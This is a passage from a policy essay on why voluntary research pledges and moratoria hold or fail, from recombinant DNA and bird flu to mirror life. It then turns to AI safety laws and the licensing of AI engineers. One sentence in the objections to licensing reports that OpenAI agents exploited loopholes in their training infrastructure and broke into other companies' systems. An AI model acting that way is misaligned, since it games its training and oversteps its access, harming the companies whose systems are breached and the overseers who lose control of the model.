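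Google's promise had no escape clause. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on aims including national security.

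Competition is a weaker excuse for Google than for Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to pause in order to reduce the danger from AI, which depends on what every developer does. Google had promised to keep out of weapons work, which it could do no matter how many rivals took on such work. Competition gave Google more to lose by keeping the promise, but it did not defeat the promise's purpose. Google could reply that democracies now needed its help, but that would mean it had changed its mind about whether the promise was right. Hassabis had also signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons as an individual, and Google's new principles did not release him from it.

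### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Scientists relaxed one of their best-known limits, the rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, soon after it began to restrict their work. An ethics board advising the US government proposed the limit in 1979, and a British committee recommended it in 1984. At about 14 days, the first sign of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Britain made the limit law in 1990, while scientists in the United States and some other countries followed it as a guideline.

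For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos did not restrict researchers in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. Its new guidelines called for public discussion and allowed specialised committees to consider proposals where there was public support and the law permitted the work.

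Counted from 1979, the limit lasted 42 years in its original form, but it held anyone back for only the last five. The society had a serious reason to reconsider, since studying embryos in their third and fourth weeks could help explain miscarriages and birth defects, and nobody could weigh that benefit properly while the work was impossible. But technical progress was hardly unforeseen, because a limit on growing embryos matters only once somebody can exceed it. The society handled the revision better than many companies do, because it acted before anyone had openly broken the limit, and it attached conditions to what it newly allowed. British researchers still had to stop at 14 days because British law still set that limit.

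### An honest exit for one researcher

A researcher may also have good reasons to leave a pledge. Colleagues can judge whether the exit is honest by checking five things.

| Requirement | What the researcher does | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger named in advance | Lists in the pledge the events that would end it | Inventing a reason after a job offer arrives |
| Notice | Announces the exit six months before acting on it | Leaving the pledge on Monday and starting the forbidden job on Tuesday |
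| Public reasons | Explains the decision where the pledge originally appeared | Hoping that nobody remembers |
| Evidence | Points to facts that other people can check | Relying on rumours about what rivals are doing |
| A cost | Gives up something valuable | Using a real trigger as cover for personal gain |

Suppose a researcher pledges not to train frontier models until a law requires independent safety tests before release. Two years later such a law passes, and an AI company offers the researcher a job that pays $300,000 a year more. The researcher publishes a statement citing the law, waits six months, and gives the first year's extra pay to charity. A colleague who made the same pledge but takes a similar job at once, because "the race is lost anyway", has broken it, even if the race is lost.

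The donation makes an insincere exit less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Over five years in the job, the researcher would still keep $1.2 million of the extra pay. A larger donation would be more convincing, but it could also trap someone with little money in a pledge that no longer does any good. When they sign, before they know who will want to leave, signatories could agree to set the donation as a share of what a person gains by leaving.

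Gorbachev met several of these requirements when he ended his nuclear test halt in 1987, because his government had named the trigger in advance and outsiders could confirm that it had occurred. Anthropic gave detailed public reasons and some evidence for version 3.0, and it lost some trust. But it gave no notice, and it did not claim that the event named in its escape clause had occurred.

Nobody can list every event that might justify leaving. A researcher might discover that a boycott is harming the patients it was meant to help. Here, Article 62 suggests asking whether the signatory could reasonably have foreseen the problem when signing. If so, they should have included an exception for it, and leaving now is a breach they should admit. If not, they can fairly ask to be released, but they should still give notice, reasons and evidence, and let someone with nothing to gain decide whether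 the excuse is good enough.

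## When funders, regulators and legislators take over a promise

A research funder can judge researchers' excuses for breaking a promise and withhold money if it rejects them. Funders usually become involved after researchers stop a risky line of work themselves. A committee then writes rules for the work, and the funder makes following them a condition of its grants. After that, the voluntary halt can end, or legislators can turn it into law. Under the grant condition, losing funding replaces colleagues' disapproval as the main penalty, and that penalty doesn't shrink as people forget the original promise.

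### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species to make recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory staff and spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had postponed an experiment of this kind in 1971 after a colleague telephoned to object.

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter deferring two kinds of experiment and asking scientists everywhere to do the same. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The halt therefore had a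 planned review and a named institution to take over from the start.

NIH set up its committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work under strict precautions. The biologist David Baltimore had warned them on the first morning that if they couldn't reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Self-interest also helped, and the historian Luis Campos says the scientists didn't start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability (Ornes, 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

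The NIH committee met as soon as the conference ended, and the guidelines appeared in the summer of 1976. They set physical precautions for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

Scientists everywhere observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt lasted only seven months, so few of them had to give up much. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could cut off funding to anyone who ignored the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval and lost some of his NIH grants.

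The guidelines also included a procedure for amending them, and NIH relaxed them within a few years as experience suggested that the dangers were small. The guidelines, which grew out of a seven-month promise, are still in force after 50 years. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover other biological hazards and would remain a condition of funding (NIH (2026)).

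### The bird flu pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days to give governments time to respond.

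Sixty days was too short for governments and the World Health Organization to finish discussing safety standards, so the researchers extended the pause. The advisory board changed its mind in March, and both papers came out in full by June. Journals can do little to enforce a halt like this, because they see a study only after the researchers have done it.

The pause lasted a year, about six times as long as the researchers had announced. They ended it on 23 January 2013, but only for countries that had settled their rules, and said that work in the United States, and American-funded work elsewhere, should wait. A month later the US health department published seven criteria for funding these experiments, including that no safer method could answer the question and that the virus could plausibly evolve in nature.

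The rules then changed repeatedly:

| Date | US government action |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Stops new funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Resumes funding, with a special review for the riskiest proposals |
| May 2024 | Announces a broader policy, to start a year later |
| May 2025 | Orders a stricter replacement and suspends some existing projects |
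| July 2026 | Bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the government planned to put the 2026 policy into effect in mid-November. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), translated from an article in *Science*, describes seven banned categories. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years. A new independent board will judge unclear cases, so the agency funding a project will no longer decide alone whether it is too dangerous.

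Researchers who hand a promise to a government can't count on controlling what it covers. The policy appears to apply to all pathogens, while the 2012 promise covered only one virus. NIH is also keeping 40 projects suspended that it stopped in 2025. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict because so much is uncertain about how it will be applied.

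### Heritable genome editing

Changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to later generations. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that creating edited babies would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. They did not ask scientists to sign a promise, and no funder or regulator was responsible for enforcing their statement worldwide.

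In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had warned the public. Chinese guidelines already forbade the work, but breaking them carried little penalty. In December 2019 a court found that He's team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

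He Jiankui had broken no personal pledge, so his case is better evidence that requests are weak than that promises are. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, asked countries to commit to a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. No worldwide moratorium followed, but China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly used a clause in the budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create edited babies. The clause blocks legal trials whether they are publicly or privately funded, but it lapses unless Congress renews it.

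Private companies have since entered the field. Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which both became publicly known in 2025, plan to research embryo editing. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding, and its backers include Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It says it is studying whether heritable editing can be made safe. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium, but they can't stop a start-up by withholding money if it has other funding.

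### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers $4 million for work towards mirror cells. One of them was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues, from countries including China, India and Brazil, published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. The paper concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would be safe. It recommended that governments not permit research with that goal and that funders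 refuse to support it. The scientists did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

The paper is worded as a recommendation, and its 38 signatures are not individual promises, although people often call it a moratorium. Some of the scientists had nevertheless given up a long-term ambition. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes he felt ill as he realised where two decades of his work might lead.

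Funders began to act within a year. Renaissance Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has taken the same position. An ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found in February 2026 that no major scientific body had yet imposed a formal moratorium.

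The strongest backing came that July from the new US policy on dangerous pathogens, which also bans federal funding for mirror life, according to Huxiu. No government had yet banned the research by law. Scientists who took part in the 2024 warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

That is encouraging, but the promise has hardly been tested. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away. The restriction may seem secure only until somebody is able to break it, like the 14-day limit on embryo research.

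The first real dispute is likely to be about mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could make drugs but would also be a big step towards a living mirror cell. Adamala would stop short of making a mirror ribosome. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the 2024 warning, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the line shouldn't be drawn just before the point of disaster, because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk.

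Others doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and to common antibiotics that should work on mirror cells. Researchers can test both the immune response and the antibiotics without making a mirror bacterium. The scientists who signed the warning have already said what would change their minds, so reassuring results could lead them to reconsider.

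### Why funders could enforce some halts

| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do the work | A few hundred at first | A few teams | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Nobody yet |
| Main source of money | NIH | NIH and a few other public funders | Public grants, but also private investors | Public funders and foundations |
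| Visibility | High, since researchers wanted to publish | High after publication | Low until a birth | Probably high, since it needs a large project |
| Commercial reward | Large, but mostly later | Small | Potentially large | Small for bacteria, larger for molecules |
| Result | Halt kept, then rules | Halt kept, then rules | At least one scientist went ahead | No known attempt since 2024 |

Dependence on a few funders probably mattered most. Suppose a laboratory gets $1.6 million of its $2 million annual budget from federal grants. If a breach cost it those grants for five years, it would lose $8 million. A start-up with $30 million from private investors and no federal grants would lose nothing. American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA also cover only people with federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues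 that Congress needs to extend them to people without it.

Funders have less influence over research that promises profit, because it attracts other money. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, during the halt, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. By then the NIH guidelines were nearly or already in place, and companies mostly chose to follow them. If the industry had developed five years earlier, the halt might have been much harder to keep. Mirror bacteria offer investors little, since chemists can already make mirror molecules without them (J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*).

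Four cases can't show which feature mattered most, especially because the features tend to occur together. Heritable editing was also the only one in which prospective parents wanted the forbidden product.

Of the cases compared here, frontier AI is most like heritable editing. The work is profitable and mostly secret. The companies get their money from investors and customers, so no public agency could stop them by withholding a grant. An institution that takes over their promises will therefore probably need the force of law.

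### What AI laws have made compulsory

Legislators have taken over parts of AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic says that its policy and similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped inform the first laws on frontier AI.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble the Californian law, takes effect in January 2027.

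Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice, but the EU's AI Act binds them either way, and following the code is the simplest way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

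| Part of a safety policy | What is now compulsory | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | The two states require companies to publish one; under the EU code they give it to regulators and sometimes publish a summary | How ambitious it is |
| Danger thresholds | Companies must define them | Where to set most of them |
| Safeguards | Companies must describe them and apply them | Which ones are good enough, subject to challenge by EU regulators |
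| Outside testing | California requires companies to disclose how far they used it; the EU code generally expects it, with exceptions | In California, whether to use it at all |
| Serious incidents | Companies must report them, usually within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and 2 to 15 days under the EU code | Whether to disclose lesser problems |
| Stopping | The EU code tells companies not to proceed while risks are unacceptable | In the EU, much of what counts as acceptable; in the two states, whether to stop at all |

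SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break or quietly drop a promise in its published plan, but lets the company revise the promise openly. Breaking the plan can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and a company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic was still able to withdraw its promise to pause.

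A law that punishes companies for breaking their own plans gives them a reason to write cautious ones, and they can keep their boldest promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with laws such as SB 53, while the goals in its safety roadmap remain nonbinding. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, but the fines are small for companies of this size.

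### Whether voluntary rules delay law

Critics of voluntary rules worry that they make legislation seem unnecessary. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that modest voluntary environmental measures by companies could reduce support for government regulation. Something similar may be happening with mirror life. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation might be enough, but that many experts changed their minds after working through scenarios of how it could fail.

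Voluntary policies may also set a low standard for the laws that follow. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the law that followed, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Both states ended up requiring companies to write the kind of document that several already published. The industry also lobbied against the stricter bills, and both governors worried about driving it away, so the companies' policies are not the only explanation.

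Asilomar offers evidence that voluntary commitments can both prompt legislation and help prevent it. The scientists' halt attracted legislators' attention, and their warning alarmed the public. Fredrickson describes years of hearings, proposed bills and attempts to stop the research in court, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in 1977. But Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, probably in part because the success of the NIH guidelines later made one seem less urgent.

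Voluntary rules can also make a law easier to write, because legislators can see which requirements companies can meet. A company that already meets them has a reason to want its rivals bound by them too, and Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. The legislators behind the Californian, New York and Illinois laws see no conflict between voluntary rules and legislation. When Bores and colleagues asked AI companies to agree on a pacing framework in September 2026, they wrote that the framework should not replace government action.

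An expiry date could make a voluntary rule less likely to delay law. The White House commitments were to last until regulations replaced them, so legislators had no deadline. Governments missed the 60-day deadline that the bird flu researchers gave them, but the main American rules were ready within 13 months. An AI company could promise to keep a safeguard until a stated date and, six months before that date, publish what it will do if no law has replaced the promise. Legislators might miss the deadline and the company might then drop the safeguard, so the promise should continue unless the company publicly explains why it is ending.

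## Professional codes, licences and oaths

The new AI laws bind companies, so an engineer who changes employers leaves those duties behind. Doctors and lawyers keep their professional duties when they change jobs. Their professions use oaths, codes and licences, which people often confuse. An oath is a solemn personal promise that acts mainly on conscience (C). A code is a set of shared rules that helps colleagues recognise a breach (p). A licence is legal permission to practise, and the body that grants it can revoke it, so a breach can end a career (L).

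Most doctors have a professional code, a licence and an oath, which makes it hard to know how much the oath contributes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) suggests that doctors may swear an oath because they are ethical, rather than behave ethically because they swore it. An oath that isn't backed by a profession may also attract few signers. One proposed in 2002 for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, had 75 signers by 2009.

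### How a licensed profession punishes a breach

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes a system for AI engineers like the one for doctors, with licences, compulsory standards and the threat of losing one's livelihood. The table shows how New York disciplines a doctor and what a similar board for AI would need.

| Step | A doctor in New York | An AI engineer |
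|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Anyone can complain, and hospitals must report some kinds of misconduct | Colleagues would need the right to report despite confidentiality agreements |
| Investigation | State investigators obtain patient records and offer the doctor an interview | Investigators would need code, training logs and internal messages |
| Hearing | Two doctors and a member of the public hear the evidence, and either side can appeal | The panel would need experts who don't depend on the company involved |
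| Sanction | The panel can censure or fine the doctor, limit the licence, or suspend or revoke it | The board would need authority over everyone who does the work |
| Public record | The state publishes the decision, and hospitals elsewhere can find it in a national database | Employers would have to check the record before hiring |

In 2017 American medical boards disciplined roughly 4,000 of the country's nearly one million doctors, or only about 0.4%, and most of those disciplined kept their licences. The consumer group Public Citizen found that between 2017 and 2019 Kentucky's board took about 2.3 serious disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, while the District of Columbia's took about 0.3. Doctors' conduct is unlikely to differ eightfold between the two places, so much of the difference probably comes from how the boards work.

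A low rate of discipline could mean that the threat of it deters misconduct, or that boards miss most misconduct. Sharma accepts that many medical boards lack the staff and money to enforce their standards, and cites a description of professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated".

### Whether a code changes decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972. It can expel members who violate the code, but software developers don't have to be members to work.

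McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had joined a company as lead developer. About half, randomly chosen, were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others were told only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them drawn from real cases, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

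The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cut pollution only during official tests. Among professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, compared with 38% of those who had not seen it.

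The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points on a single question. Both groups had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the comparison shows only what the code adds to a general reminder. The code may have a larger effect on people who haven't had that reminder. Finally, the participants reported what they would do, with no job or bonus at stake.

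News stories may influence developers more than rules do. In a study by McNamara and colleagues, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers did not choose at random who knew about the scandal, so those 19 students may have been more careful to begin with.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies as evidence that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. The research on business is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

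### Whether an oath makes people honest

A well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more truthful when they signed an honesty declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to replicate the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments. Experiments that test whether taking an oath matters, rather than where people sign, have had better results. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues found that a signed oath halved lying when the instructions explicitly called false statements lies. The effect was weaker when the instructions were neutral.

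The largest test of honesty oaths, led by Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University, appeared in 2025. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes how more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States earned money for online tasks and then reported their income for tax, knowing they could keep more by lying. The researchers compared 21 different oaths with no oath at all. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax that people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect. Experts could not predict which oaths would work best, so it makes sense to test an oath's wording before asking people to swear it.

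These results are good evidence that a promise can change behavior for a few minutes when small sums are involved. A researcher's pledge has to work years later, perhaps when millions of dollars in shares are at stake. Nobody seems to have tested whether an honesty oath still has an effect even a month later.

Some professional oaths are backed by penalties, while others are not. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) cites the MBA Oath for business graduates and the Dutch Banker's Oath. The MBA Oath is voluntary and carries no penalty. The Banker's Oath has been mandatory for Dutch bank employees since 2015, and a disciplinary body can fine them up to €25,000 or bar them from banking for up to three years. If Dutch bankers behave better, that may be due more to the penalties than to the oath.

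### Doctors at executions

The American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to take part in executions, including by prescribing the drugs, inserting the needle or monitoring the prisoner's vital signs. Sharma cites this rule as an example of a profession taking a moral stand, but doctors have continued to take part. In a 2001 survey by Neil Farber and colleagues, 41% of the 413 doctors who replied said they would do at least one of the things the code forbids. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

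The American Medical Association can expel a member, but most American doctors don't belong to it, and only a state board can take away a licence. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline any doctor who did more than attend an execution. State law required a doctor to be present, so the prison authorities sued, and in 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the board could not punish doctors for taking part. Executions in the state had stopped in the meantime, partly because of the dispute. The threat to doctors' licences had interfered with executions far more than the association's code had, but the state could limit the board's power to carry it out.

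Many states also keep secret the names of doctors who take part in executions, which makes complaints less likely. No American doctor appears to have lost a licence for helping at one.

In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, announced that it would revoke the certification of members who took part in lethal injections. Many hospitals require that certification, so an anaesthetist who lost it could also lose their job, even if the state took no action against their licence.

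### Psychologists and interrogations

The American Psychological Association's officials weakened its rules. After the September 2001 attacks, psychologists advised on interrogations at Guantánamo Bay and secret CIA prisons. In 2005 an association task force concluded that psychologists could ethically help with national security interrogations. Most of the task force's voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies.

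The association later hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. His 2015 report found that the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose, mainly to please the department, which employed many psychologists. Hoffman also found that the ethics office had mishandled complaints against prominent national security psychologists to protect them. Behnke and several military psychologists named in the report rejected its findings and sued for defamation.

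In 2008, ordinary members voted for a stricter rule that would keep psychologists out of places that violated international law, but the association did not make it an enforceable part of its ethics code. A month after Hoffman's report, the association's governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations.

The execution cases show that a profession may be unable to enforce a strict rule. The interrogation case is a more worrying precedent for AI, because the people in charge of the rules wanted to please a powerful employer. An association of AI researchers would probably draw many of its experts from a few companies, and those companies would have much more to lose from a strict code than the Defense Department did.

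### Proposals for an AI oath or licence

No country appears to require AI researchers to hold a licence. AI companies don't generally require staff to join a professional body, and almost anyone can use the title "AI researcher" or "AI engineer".

The proposed oaths are at an early stage. Suskind (2025), a surgeon, argues in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* that AI engineers will affect human health as profoundly as doctors do. The *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners*, from OCTAI, a group in Oxford that studies theology and AI, is a draft open to public edits. The group plans to let people take the oath formally later. For now they can sign a companion letter, the *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, whose 97 confirmed signatories have endorsed a set of statements but have not yet taken an oath.

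That number understates the interest in professional standards. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Emma Logan, deputy president of the British Computer Society, called for the AI industry to professionalise. Four in five of the society's members said in a survey that they wanted recognised ethical training or certification. The members range from students to executives and work across computing, so the survey is weak evidence about people who train frontier models. People who want a certificate may also be less willing to accept a body that can end their careers.

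A compulsory licence would need a new law. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) suggested that Congress or the states create a licensing body to set entry requirements, write standards and hear complaints. A witness mentioned the idea at a Senate subcommittee hearing (Fordham University, *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*), but no licensing law has followed. Sharma renewed the proposal in October 2026, acknowledging that it was "not a quick fix" (Gosier, 2026, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*).

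### What a licence could add

A licence would allow penalties for misconduct to apply beyond a single employer. At present, an engineer who skips a required safety test to meet a deadline may lose their job, but a rival company can hire them. If a licensing board revoked the engineer's licence, no company in the country could legally hire them for that work.

Whether this would be enough depends on the chance of being caught. The researcher in the earlier example gained $3.35 million a year by staying in a job they had promised to leave. Suppose losing a licence would cost them $20 million in future pay, another invented figure. The chance of losing it would have to exceed about 17% to outweigh one year's gain. A board that rarely investigated would fall far short of that, though the 0.4% rate for doctors isn't a fair comparison, because most doctors have done nothing wrong.

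The stronger argument may be that a licence helps people refuse orders. Sharma says it would let engineers dissent without resigning, because they could point to a professional rule. It would also weaken the excuse that somebody else would do the work, since any replacement would need a licence and face the same rule. A standard could specify what staff may tell an outside evaluator, which was in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

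A licensing board would enforce the profession's rules, not its members' private promises. If a researcher broke a pledge to stop making models more capable, the board could act only if the profession had adopted the same rule. The profession probably would not adopt it, because most members would earn their living from that work. Licensing is therefore better suited to promises about care, such as testing a model properly and reporting the results honestly, than to promises to stop.

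### Objections to licensing

Schneier points out in *Licensing AI Engineers* that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old. It continues partly because the work is hard to define. Sharma would clearly include training a model but leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model should count. The licensing body would decide, and could revise its decision as the technology changed.

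Sharma would also exempt people in research laboratories and open-source projects, arguing that they aren't building products for the public. Similarly, doctors who only do laboratory research don't need a licence to treat patients. But an AI model can do damage before anyone sells it. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 had first exploited loopholes in OpenAI's training infrastructure, according to O'Sullivan. Legislators could instead require a licence for anyone training a model above a certain size, whatever its purpose. California uses a similar threshold to decide which companies its AI law covers.

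Most American states exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, because the company is responsible for the product, and only about a fifth of the country's engineers are licensed. AI companies would surely ask for the same exemption, and it would leave out most of the people an AI licence was meant to cover.

Even with a clear definition, a board needs standards to enforce. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that proposals for licensing and other kinds of AI regulation lack agreed technical measures of trustworthy AI. Sharma answers that medicine began with crude minimum standards too. A board could start by punishing obvious misconduct, such as faking a safety test, while experts still disagree about which tests are best.

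Licences can also keep out capable people. Nearly a third of American workers need one, and Sharma concedes that some of the rules make little sense. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Requiring a degree could exclude self-taught programmers and make it harder for researchers from other countries to enter the field. An exam open to everyone would do less harm, especially if only people who train the largest models needed a licence.

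Members of a profession may use a licensing board to protect themselves. Dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board when it ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board is not automatically exempt from antitrust law. To counter capture, Sharma proposes appointing as many non-practising members as practising ones and having a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. That would help with complaints against individuals. Unless people outside the industry also had a say in writing the rules, it would do less about the problem at the American Psychological Association, where officials shaped the rules to suit an employer.

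A national licence does not bind researchers abroad, and a company could move some of its training to a country without one. Sharma told Gosier that the United States is unlikely to slow AI development unless rival countries do too. This objection applies less to rules that make engineers more careful without slowing them much. A government could also require a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in its market, wherever the company trained it, though that would not cover models used only inside the company.

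Licensing people may also matter less as AI systems do more of the research. In engineering, a senior person usually has to sign for work that others did. An AI engineer could similarly sign for the work of a thousand agents, but the signature would mean little if nobody could check that much work.

Some of these problems disappear if the government approves AI systems instead of people. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, proposed an approval process in October 2026 like the Food and Drug Administration's. A regulator could then block a dangerous model no matter who built it. Sharma objects that licensing companies or products would strengthen the largest companies, which can best afford the process. Governments could both license people and approve AI systems, just as they license doctors and approve drugs.

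A voluntary register would be easier to set up than either. A professional body could admit researchers who passed an exam and accepted its code, investigate complaints, and publish the names of anyone it expelled. At first, expulsion would have little effect, because companies could hire unregistered staff. It would matter more if insurers or government customers required registered engineers to approve a company's models. Hospitals' demand for certified anaesthetists similarly gave force to a rule that the American Medical Association could not enforce.
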